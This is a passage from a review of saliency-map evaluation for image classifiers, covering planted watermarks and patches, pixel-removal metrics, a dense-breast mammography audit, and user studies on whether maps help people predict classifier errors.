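All four methods marked the tag for the network that relied on it (first row), but they also marked it for a network that hardly used it (second row), so a bright tag is weak evidence of reliance. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag's outline slightly better for the control network (0.76) than for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag, but on all three datasets it was also the most prone to marking the tag for the control network.

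The third row covers a user who has only ordinary X-rays and doesn't know that a tag matters. Guided backpropagation produced largely similar maps for the two networks, so they would give this user little sign of a problem. The other methods' maps did differ between the networks, but a user normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with. Gradient maps are also noisy, so the maps of two sound networks might differ as much. No method reliably revealed the blurred-background cue to Adebayo and colleagues, even when they knew about it.

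They advise using maps to confirm a suspicion. The user has to find pictures that contain the suspected cue and draw the map for the class associated with that cue. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may detect unsuspected cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on that task.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive demonstration from 2022, compares networks trained to tell cats from dogs. Depending on the network, 0%, 50% or 100% of the cats in the training pictures had a watermark in the corner. The demonstration measures how many of the brightest 0.5% of pixels in a gradient map fall inside the watermark's rectangle.

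When every cat in the training images had a watermark, the network labelled watermarked dogs "cat" and unmarked cats "dog". For the watermarked dogs, most of the brightest pixels lay in the watermark, which explained the error. The maps for the unmarked cats were less clear, and a few did not highlight the corner where the watermark would have been. When only half of the training cats had watermarks, very few maps of misclassified, unmarked cats highlighted that corner. Google PAIR concludes that saliency maps are poor at showing what is missing from an image.

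For example, suppose a unit in the network adds ReLU(w − 0.3) to the "cat" score, where w is the strength of the watermark. Without a watermark, w is 0 and the unit outputs 0. Raising w slightly leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is 0 and the corner stays dark in the saliency map, even though a watermark there would have produced the right answer.

But a dark corner in the map may be correct for some pictures. As Google PAIR points out, the network trained on the half-marked cats also learned something about the animals, and it may have got some unmarked cats wrong because it had learned too little about cats.

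Another network in the demonstration relied on the animal's colour. Its maps marked the face and body, as a person would expect, so a user could wrongly conclude that the network was sound. The occlusion results depended on the size of the box. Covering the corner with one large box changed the first network's answer, but with a finer grid, no single box hid enough of the watermark, and the map no longer marked the corner.

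Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used a similar design to test whether maps mark a watermark because the network learned from it. They trained three kinds of network, using a set of 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. For the first kind, the watermark was informative because it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For the second, it appeared on half of each, and for the third, on none. The first kind's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the test pictures had watermarks on cats and dogs equally often, which shows that it had learned to use the watermark.

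They then drew maps of each test picture with and without the watermark. The watermark's area received about twice as much importance per pixel as the picture as a whole when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. This was true of all three kinds of network and all five methods, among them integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained 2% to 3%.

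A person looking at one of these maps would have almost no way to tell whether the network had learned the cue. This criticism doesn't undermine Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery of the tag on the horse pictures, because they also saw the answers change when they removed the tag and when they pasted it onto a car, which is much stronger evidence than the map alone.

Clark and colleagues attribute the effect to the watermark's brightness and sharp edges. To separate the two, they reversed the coding of the pixels, so that high numbers stood for dark colours, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well. But in one version of LRP and in a relative of integrated gradients, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. These maps therefore depended on the size of the stored numbers, which is arbitrary.

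Part of the result may still reflect what the networks compute. A network may have to use a watermark that carries no information about the label. If the mark adds 3 to the brightness of everything it covers, a network that needs the brightness of the fur underneath has to measure the mark and subtract 3. Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them, whose AUC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half the pictures had one. Clark and colleagues measured whether the watermark was informative, but not whether the networks used it. They also discarded the signs of the map values and didn't test Grad-CAM or occlusion.

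### Patches that force an answer

A stronger way to plant a cause is to train the network so that a small patch triggers a particular wrong answer. When such a patch changes the answer, there is little doubt about the cause. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by adding patches to about one in 3,000 ImageNet training pictures and changing their labels. A smiley emoji then made a ResNet-50 network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, whatever else the picture showed, and a strawberry on a red wolf made it answer "goose" 92% of the time.

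One study ran 16 saliency methods on 100 pictures with patches, using ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and calculated the correlation between each map and the patch's true outline. It scored an edge detector the same way for comparison. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though the plain gradient and four methods that alter the picture did slightly better than it on average. The rest did not.

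An earlier version of this comparison scored each map by its average pixel-by-pixel distance from the outline, and only occlusion consistently beat a blank map. That score is harsh because it can rank a blank map above one that clearly locates the patch. The patch is 64 by 64 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, or 8.2% of the area, so a blank map is wrong by 1 on 8.2% of the pixels and has a distance of 0.082. An invented map with the value 0.5 on the patch and 0.05 everywhere else is ten times as bright on the patch, and its correlation with the outline is 1. Yet its distance is 0.087, so it loses to the blank map. In one respect the blank map is also too easy to beat, since lighting a single pixel inside the patch is enough. The comparison with the edge detector is more reliable, and most methods still do poorly on it.

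Occlusion had an advantage in this test because it covers compact squares and the cause was a compact square. Casper and colleagues note that it works poorly when the cause is very small, very large or spread over several places. The 16 methods did not include plain Grad-CAM, and occlusion's success doesn't show that Grad-CAM would have succeeded too, because the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps was only 0.254 in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison.

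The test also made the task easier for all the methods by using pictures that contained the patch. An engineer who doesn't know about the emoji would first have to come across such a picture, and might then guess the cause without a map.

### Do better classifiers have better-placed maps?

Medical researchers often take a saliency map that highlights areas outside the relevant anatomy as a sign that a network will fail at other hospitals. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began with this assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* but came to doubt it.

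The first experiment used synthetic pictures in which the network had to tell one cross from two. During training, a box in the lower left or right corner indicated the answer. In the test pictures, the box was on the opposite side. An ordinary network used the box and got everything wrong. Training methods that discouraged the use of anything except the crosses improved both the answers and the maps, with one exception. A network trained with everything around the crosses scrambled gave good answers, but its maps still marked the box. It could not have been relying on the box, because it would then have failed the test.

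In the X-ray experiments, the giveaway was the hospital for one task, detecting an enlarged heart, and the direction of the X-ray beam for the other, detecting pneumonia. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital or one view, and in the test this was reversed. Viviano and colleagues measured how well integrated-gradients maps overlapped with the relevant region, where 1 means identical areas. The table shows the averages over ten training runs for four of their six training methods:

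| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Surroundings scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Penalty if scrambling the surroundings changes the activations | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for gradients outside the region | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, the network that generalized best had the worst-placed maps. For the heart, the best network's maps were barely better than the ordinary network's. So moving the bright areas into the right region does not guarantee a better classifier, and a classifier may improve without its maps looking any better.

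The maps were still somewhat informative. When Viviano and colleagues trained ordinary networks on data without the giveaway, the AUC for the heart rose from 0.70 to 0.93 and the overlap from 0.33 to 0.42. For pneumonia, the AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.76 and the overlap from 0.05 to 0.10. The overlap improved, but a person looking at one map could hardly use a difference that small.

The outlines may be part of the problem. For the heart, the "relevant region" was a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray. The direction of the beam changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a network can use the same regions a doctor would and still base its diagnosis on the beam direction. A saliency map can't reveal this because it shows only which locations mattered, not which features at those locations.

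### Ground truth from questions about rendered scenes

It is hard to know which region of a photograph a network needs, because an object's surroundings also carry information. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, avoided this problem by using visual question answering on computer-generated scenes. Each of their 10,000 pictures shows three to ten simple objects placed at random on a plain grey surface, so the background holds no clues. The rendering software can also identify which pixels belong to each object.

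The question determines which object matters. To answer "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", a network has to find that sphere and can ignore everything else. A map for this question should mark the sphere, and a map for a question about another object in the same scene should be different. The benchmark has 39,761 of these simple questions. Another 100,000 involve counting, comparing or spatial relations, and it is less clear which objects a map should mark for these. In "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the cube and the objects to its left are certainly relevant, but one could define the relevant set in several ways. Arras and colleagues therefore made three outlines per complex question, from strict to lenient, and a fourth that covers every object.

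They score a map in two ways:

mass accuracy = map values inside the outline / map values in the whole picture

rank accuracy = share of the K brightest pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels in the outline.

Suppose the sphere covers 200 pixels and the map's values add up to 50, of which 40 lies on the sphere. The mass accuracy is then 0.8. If 150 of the map's 200 brightest pixels are on the sphere, the rank accuracy is 0.75. Neither score requires the map to fill the whole outline, which is sensible because a network may need only part of an object.

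Arras and colleagues compared ten methods on a network designed for such questions, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons. Their scores are best cases, because they tried ten ways of combining the colour channels and various settings for the methods, then reported whichever did best against the outlines. Someone investigating a real error has no outline to use in choosing among these options.

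The benchmark can also misjudge maps when the network answers incorrectly. If a network answers correctly on randomly arranged scenes, it almost certainly used the right object. But if it answers "metal" when the cyan sphere is rubber, it may have used the material of a nearby metal cube. The correct map would then mark the cube, and the benchmark would count that map as wrong.

### Tests that remove pixels

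When nobody knows the cause, researchers often test a map with deletion and insertion, as Zhang and colleagues did with their bird maps. They remove or restore the most salient pixels first, plot the class probability as it changes, and use the area under the curve as the score. Suppose deletion takes the probability of "seal" from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for one map, and from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for another. The averages are 0.34 and 0.54. The first map is better because removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers the probability more.

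Something has to replace the removed pixels, and the replacement can affect the score. As with occlusion's grey square, the "seal" score may fall only because the network has never seen such a picture. Also, if a map marks the cow precisely, removing those pixels leaves a cow-shaped gap whose outline the network might recognise.

Two methods try to deal with this. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain; Hooker and colleagues, 2019) removes the most salient pixels from every training picture and trains a new network on the altered pictures. Such pictures are then no longer unfamiliar to the network, so a large drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held information it needed. In the 2019 experiments, several saliency methods did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels. But ROAR tests the new network, not the one whose errors need explaining. If sand on the left and sand on the right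 both indicate "seal", removing the left side from all pictures doesn't lower the new network's accuracy, even if the old one relied on that side. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) also points out that ROAR can be used to evaluate only a method as a whole, not a single map.

ROAD (RemOve And Debias) keeps the original network and fills each gap with values interpolated from the neighbouring pixels. This takes much less computation than retraining and makes the picture look more natural, though a smooth patch in rough sand is still unusual.

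Tomsett and colleagues checked whether removal tests give consistent results, using a network with 86% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. One test removed pixels cumulatively, starting with the most or least salient. Another removed one pixel at a time and correlated the change in the output with the pixel's value in the map. They replaced the removed pixels with the average colour or with random colours. The results were sensitive to details such as the replacement colour, and the tests could rank the saliency methods differently from one picture to the next. The tests also did not seem to measure the same thing.

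An earlier example shows why two reasonable tests can give different results for the same map. If the evidence for "seal" is min(x1 + x2, 1) and there is plenty of sand on both sides, removing either side alone doesn't change the score. A map that marks both sides will therefore fail a test that removes one region at a time, but it will pass a cumulative test because the score falls sharply once the second side is also removed.

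### Breast MRI: the effect of the replacement

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the replacement matters in practice. They trained a vision transformer to distinguish malignant lesions, benign lesions and no lesion in breast MRI scans, and tested its maps on 116 scans. They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, white or the darkest shade of the scan, or using attention masking, which makes the transformer skip the removed patches in its attention step and so needs no replacement.

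These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest shade in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

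With black patches, a random order did almost as well as the best map and better than HiResCAM. The black squares were far darker than anything in the scans, so they probably ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. All the scores in that column are close to 0.33, the confidence expected from guessing among three classes. Attention masking distinguished the methods from a random order far better, and Poolpol and colleagues recommend it for transformers.

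They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. This is a little overstated for the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across layers, took the first two places every time. Only their order changed, by margins well within the statistical uncertainty. The replacement did drastically affect whether the other methods seemed any better than chance. HiResCAM's poor result is surprising because it multiplies each cell by its own gradient and so avoids the averaging that can distort Grad-CAM.

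A second pitfall is comparing Grad-CAM with maps that don't depend on a class, such as raw attention weights. The comparison is unfair because a deletion test measures confidence in one particular class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore also averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes. Averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random order and worse than the 0.407 for plain last-layer attention. Grad-CAM's advantage evidently came from being computed for a specific class.

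The maps' appearance did not predict these scores well. For a malignant example, all the class-specific methods marked the lesion, though their scores differed widely. For a scan without a lesion, the two best methods produced quite different maps. The transformer was only 57% accurate, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better classifiers.

### A bad map or a bad classifier?

When a map misses a tumour, there are two possible explanations. The classifier may have used the tumour and the map failed to show it. Or the classifier may have ignored the tumour, in which case the map is right. To decide between them, one has to remove the tumour from the picture and see whether the score changes:

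| | Removing the tumour lowers the score | Removing the tumour changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Map bright on the tumour | The map is right | Bad map, and false reassurance about the classifier |
| Map dark on the tumour | Bad map | The map is right, and the classifier ignores the tumour |

Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, designed an audit that can separate the two cases in the bottom row, which scores that compare maps with outlines can't do. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram because it appears white, as many tumours do. Jaheen wanted to know whether saliency maps are worse for women with dense breasts and, if so, whether the maps or the classifiers cause the difference.

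The audit covers 1,345 mammograms with malignant lesions that radiologists had outlined. Fifteen classifiers, of three convolutional designs, learned to tell malignant from benign lesions, and each mammogram went to classifiers whose training data excluded that patient. Jaheen drew Grad-CAM, integrated-gradients and occlusion maps.

Large lesions are easy to hit by accident, so the scores have to allow for chance. One score is whether the brightest point of the map lies within 5 millimetres of the lesion, which Jaheen compares with the probability that a random point in the breast would do so. The other compares brightness per pixel:

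energy lift = log2 (average map value on the lesion / average map value in the rest of the breast).

A uniform map scores 0 whatever the size of the lesion, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. A small correction keeps the score finite when the lesion receives no brightness. In an invented example, one lesion covers 1% of the breast and receives 4% of its map's total brightness, while another covers 20% and receives 30%. The energy lift is 2.0 bits for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the first map is much better at singling out its lesion.

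The maps initially looked worse in dense breasts. Grad-CAM's brightest point hit 44% of the lesions there and 58% in other breasts, whereas a random point would have hit about the same share in both. Grad-CAM's energy lift was also 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts, a 45% lower ratio.

Much of this came from the kind of cancer. In dense breasts, 59% of the lesions were calcifications, clusters of tiny specks, compared with 32% in other breasts, and calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. After adjusting for lesion type, size and similar differences, Jaheen obtained these gaps in energy lift:

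| Method | Gap before adjustment (bits) | Gap after adjustment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Only occlusion's gap remained statistically significant, and most of it came from one of the three designs. The result also depends on the assumption that lesion type affects all three methods equally. When Jaheen dropped that assumption, occlusion's gap shrank to −0.24 bits, close to −0.17 for Grad-CAM and −0.19 for integrated gradients, and none of the three was significant.

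The adjustment may also remove too much of the gap. If dense tissue hides solid masses, so that doctors mainly find calcifications, the difference in lesion type is itself an effect of density. Adjusting only for factors that can't result from density left Grad-CAM with a gap of 0.51 bits. Whatever the cause, patients with dense breasts receive worse maps.

Jaheen then tested where the unadjusted gap came from. A filter that marks small bright spots, without using any classifier, scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there do stand out less. But the gaps for all three saliency methods were larger, which suggests the images alone don't account for them. The gap disappeared in networks with random weights, so it depended on something the classifiers had learned.

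The most direct test was whether the classifiers used the lesion at all. Jaheen filled in the lesion and a 5-millimetre margin from the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the malignancy score fell. Filling in any region might disturb a classifier, so the test subtracts the average fall for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast:

reliance = fall when the lesion is filled in − average fall when other regions are filled in.

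The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, by 0.34 on the scale of the class score, or 0.24 after adjustment. They were also less accurate there, with an AUC of 0.755 compared with 0.820. In a ROAD test, removing the most salient pixels lowered the score more than removing the least salient ones in 94% to 99% of the mammograms. This test is easy to pass, but the result means the maps nearly always carried some information about what the classifiers used.

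So some of the maps that missed a cancer were probably accurate, because the classifier made little use of the cancer. A better saliency method would not help those patients. The filled-in mammograms don't always show whether the classifier used the cancer, since a tumour may also distort tissue outside the 5-millimetre margin, and a classifier could respond to that distortion even after the tumour is filled in.

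## Do the maps help people understand or predict errors?

A saliency map can be accurate and still mislead its reader. Researchers test whether maps help by asking people to predict a model's output and comparing those who see maps with those who don't. The reasoning is that someone who understands a classifier better should also predict its errors better.

### Two early successes

The paper that introduced Grad-CAM includes two favourable tests. In the first, crowd workers named which of two objects a map depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so Guided Grad-CAM's gain was 11 percentage points over guessing and 17 over guided backpropagation. The test measured only whether workers could tell what a map depicted, since they did not have to predict the network's answer.

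In the second test, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 workers to compare maps from VGG-16 with maps from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. The workers gave ratings from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers could evidently recognise the better network from its maps. But guided backpropagation alone produced most of this effect, and its maps barely change when the network's weights are random. The test also used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so the workers saw no errors.

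### Forecasting hits and misses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave 64 people with a technical background the harder task of predicting whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat, or in other trials a horse, in a new photograph. Participants first saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each of the 12, made by layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph.

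Participants who saw maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's results, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The network was wrong on 8 of the 14 test photographs, so someone who always predicted an error would have scored 57.1%. People mostly expected the network to be right. Averaged over all participants, they predicted 79.4% of its correct results but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

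The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%, which appear to be for the group with maps. If so, the maps helped mainly with errors, though participants still did worse than random guessing. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare kinds of result.

Maps of the missed objects were almost useless. When the network detected hardly any evidence for a horse, the "horse" map was nearly blank. Like Google PAIR's maps of unmarked cats, it couldn't show what was missing.

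The maps also changed what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought mattered to the network. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things one can point to, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% among those who saw no maps, who mentioned colour and background more often. Colour, contrast and lighting have no particular location for a map to mark, so a person who relies on the map may stop considering them.

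### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether people can work out which wrong label a classifier gave. They showed crowd workers an ImageNet photograph with its correct label and told them that an algorithm had misidentified it. The workers then tried to pick the algorithm's label from five options, four of them chosen at random from ImageNet's other labels.

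Some workers also saw five maps of the photograph. One came from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad. The other three came from a method that searches for a small part of the photograph sufficient to preserve the classifier's output. These maps kept 20%, 40% and 50% of the photograph.

The maps made people worse at the task. In the first experiment, workers chose correctly 73% of the time with maps and 81% without, but the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. A stricter second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and put each worker in only one. Workers in that experiment chose correctly 63% of the time with maps and 73% without. In total, 150 workers gave 3,800 answers.

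Shen and Huang had sorted the errors by their probable cause, which they judged by eye. These are the results of the second experiment:

| Probable cause of the error | Photographs | Correct guesses with maps | Correct guesses without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier considered only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
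| It relied on the scene or background | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The ImageNet label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Only the drops for look-alike classes and for backgrounds were statistically significant. The drop for look-alike classes may partly reflect the study's design. In an invented example, a classifier mistakes one kind of fox for another, and the other options are a teapot, a bridge, a violin and a bus. The right choice is obvious without a map, so five maps that black out or recolour the fox can only make the choice harder.

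The drop for backgrounds is more worrying, because maps should be good at exposing spurious cues. In one case, the classifier labeled a bathroom "shower curtain" although it had no curtain. However, there were only 18 such photographs. Shen and Huang also showed all the maps together, so a single well-chosen map might have done better.

### The right region beside a wrong answer

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations help people predict how a visual question answering (VQA) model will perform. Each of the 280 crowd workers saw 100 photographs, all with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Different groups also saw the model's attention map, a Grad-CAM map, a bar chart of its confidence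 in its top five answers, or no aid. None of the three aids made a statistically significant difference to how accurately workers predicted.

Feedback did help workers predict the model's behavior. Some workers learned the outcome after each of the first 50 photographs. On the next 50, they predicted successes and failures 13.09 percentage points more accurately than workers without feedback, who scored 62.66%. Accuracy in predicting the model's exact answers rose from 21.27% to 51.11%. The workers had learned that the model tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time.

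The maps did contain some information about failures. A small network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and image features. These networks learned from far more than 50 examples, so comparing them with people is unfair, but the result suggests that people had trouble extracting information that was there. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that they easily imagined patterns in the maps when they tried the task themselves.

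In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), Ray, Cogswell and colleagues found one reason why such maps mislead. Users expected the model to answer correctly when its map marked the region a person would look at. But the maps matched human attention almost equally well whether the model was right or wrong, with rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.31. For example, when the model was asked what kind of truck a picture showed, its map correctly marked the truck, but the model answered "pickup" for a dump truck.

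As a remedy, Ray and colleagues proposed error maps. They trained a second network to predict whether the VQA model would fail, using the picture, the question, and the model's attention weights and answer scores. They then applied Grad-CAM to the second network's "failure" output to map the regions that contributed to a prediction of failure. If the map marks the truck, the user should be suspicious of an answer about the truck.

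Here is how often users correctly judged whether the model would be right:

| What users saw | All answers | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary attention maps | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Attention maps chosen for helpfulness, and error maps | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Attention maps trained to resemble human attention, and error maps | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

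With the third kind of display, users recognised 11 percentage points more of the wrong answers than without maps, but they also distrusted more of the right ones. Ray and colleagues describe the improvement as 30%, but overall accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points. The second network's predictions were about 70% accurate, so a plain warning from it might have worked better than a map. The attention maps also changed when the error maps were added, so the gain may not come from the error maps alone.

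An error map explains a second network, which predicts when the VQA model will fail. The map can be faithful to that network without showing how the VQA model reached its answer. Ray and colleagues made artificial maps that were bright in the centre when the second network expected success and random when it expected failure. On Ray and colleagues' automatic measure of helpfulness, these maps scored far higher than real error maps, although they didn't reflect how the VQA model worked.

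### A place or a property

Whether a map helps depends on what distinguishes the classes. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 participants on three tasks. In one, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it told apart the leaves of two plant families, which differ in details like veins and edges. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

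Participants studied 15 photographs in three rounds of five, each with the classifier's answer and, in most groups, a map. After each round, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without maps. Half of the classifier's answers for the huskies and foxes were wrong, so participants couldn't reliably predict them just by recognising the animal. One control group saw maps of eye-catching areas, made without the classifier, to control for the possibility that having any map made people more attentive.

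The table shows each group's average accuracy divided by that of the group without maps:

| Kind of map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

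Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 62% to 82% on the huskies and wolves, the clearest success in any of these studies. No method improved accuracy on the foxes compared with the group without maps.

Colin and colleagues attribute the difference to a limit of saliency maps, which show where the important regions of an image are but not what in them matters. This limit matters little when the classifier relies on snow, but a great deal when it relies on a fox's ears. Their finding that maps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike supports this explanation. Three tasks are too few to rule out others, but this one is consistent with Shen and Huang's result for look-alike classes.

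Colin and colleagues compared how much each method had helped people with its deletion score, an automatic measure of how well the method ranks pixels. They found no relation or a slightly negative one.

### Practitioners with many maps

Engineers can examine as many maps as they like and combine them with other evidence. *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which researchers watched 18 machine-learning practitioners do this for an hour each. The practitioners had to decide whether a classifier for ten bird species was ready for use. The researchers had planted several faults in it. For example, every Gila woodpecker in the training pictures appeared with a cactus, and no other species did.

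The practitioners had SmoothGrad maps of individual pictures, and crowd workers had described the highlighted features. The software used these descriptions to calculate statistics, such as how often "cactus" appeared with each predicted species. Two thirds of the practitioners found faults, and the average was 3.5 faults with suitable corrections. This average leaves out three experienced participants who found fewer than two. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed.

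The study shows how people go wrong when using saliency maps. Some participants assumed that the maps marked good features in correctly classified pictures and bad features in misclassified ones. Others drew conclusions from very few pictures. One decided early that the classifier relied too much on colour, found confirmation in other species and stopped looking for anything else. Until someone prompted them, most participants also overlooked spurious cues that led to correct answers.

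The words and statistics helped with properties that a map can't show. Some participants saw from the statistics that the classifier used red to recognise pine grosbeaks. They then looked at the one American goldfinch that it had mistaken for a pine grosbeak and found that the brightness of the photograph had made the bird look reddish, which they couldn't have worked out from the statistics or the map alone.

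### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent user studies of maps mostly don't test whether people can predict errors. Bilgiç and colleagues had 200 people name the object that a map focused on, much as in the first Grad-CAM test. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) had 43 people name an object from the region that a map selected. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students whether each map contained enough information and made them trust the classification. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the relevant parts of paintings and then ranked seven maps by how well they matched those marks, which measures plausibility.

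*EPIC* (2025) comes closer, because its participants judged whether a classifier was right. But they saw explanations built from typical parts of each class, and the significant result was for correct predictions. Confidence is also a poor measure of understanding. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles more accurately when they saw an AI's answer. Seeing an explanation afterward raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

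A test without human readers adds to the doubts. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether errors could be predicted from how strongly each map concentrated on a given region of the chest. Ray and colleagues' users followed roughly this rule. The test covered 303,768 decisions by each of two models, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at two others. Adding the measure of concentration to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, a pattern that indicated a correct answer at one hospital even indicated an error at another.

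### Why the results differ

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a condition without maps, 55.3% found some benefit, 70.2% found no effect on some measure and 29.8% found some harm. The figures overlap because one study can report all three, and they don't reflect how large the effects were.

The task explains much of the variation in results. When people labelled the pictures themselves, maps seldom helped, and only when the AI was right. Müller cites a 2019 study in which Sayres and colleagues found that maps helped doctors recognise a disease that was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. When people judged the AI, maps tended to help more if the AI was wrong, especially if the error came from a spurious cue. Even then the effect could be limited. Participants in Adebayo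 and colleagues' experiments, for instance, recommended a biased classifier less often when they saw maps, but did not reject it outright.

The results also depend on what the maps are compared with. In a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, people chose between four possible answers labelled only "class 1", "class 2" and so on, each with its own map. They did better than guessing, as one would expect when the maps are the only clue. Shen and Huang's workers could already rely on what they saw in the photograph, which is much harder for a map to improve on.

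The results conflict most sharply on maps of spurious backgrounds, which helped Colin and colleagues' participants but hindered Shen and Huang's. The number of related maps participants saw may explain the difference. Colin and colleagues' participants repeatedly saw one classifier's answers for the same two animals, so they could notice if the maps kept highlighting the background. Shen and Huang's participants had to interpret isolated errors from a classifier with 1,000 classes. The studies also differ in other ways, and no experiment has varied only the number of maps.

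Müller found that maps helped more in every study that combined them with information about what the AI had detected, such as similar pictures or scores for named concepts. However, about half of the publications in the review used their user study to promote a new technique, so the comparisons may favour the added information. *ConEx* (2026) extends this work to maps of single concepts. Its 58 participants described each concept in their own words, which tests whether people agree on what a map shows. They did not have to predict the classifier's errors.

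## How can questions about images uncover what a classifier's errors have in common?

Saliency maps explain one photograph at a time. To find what a hundred errors have in common, an engineer has to sort through a hundred maps by hand. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limits the maps' use in systematic testing. Words are easier to handle in bulk because a program can count them. A vision-language model can answer the same questions about every photograph in a test set, and a program can then check which answers are associated with errors. This method needs only predictions from the classifier.

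The aim is to find error slices, which are groups of images that share a describable attribute, such as "on a beach", and on which the classifier does much worse.

### Asking, grouping and counting

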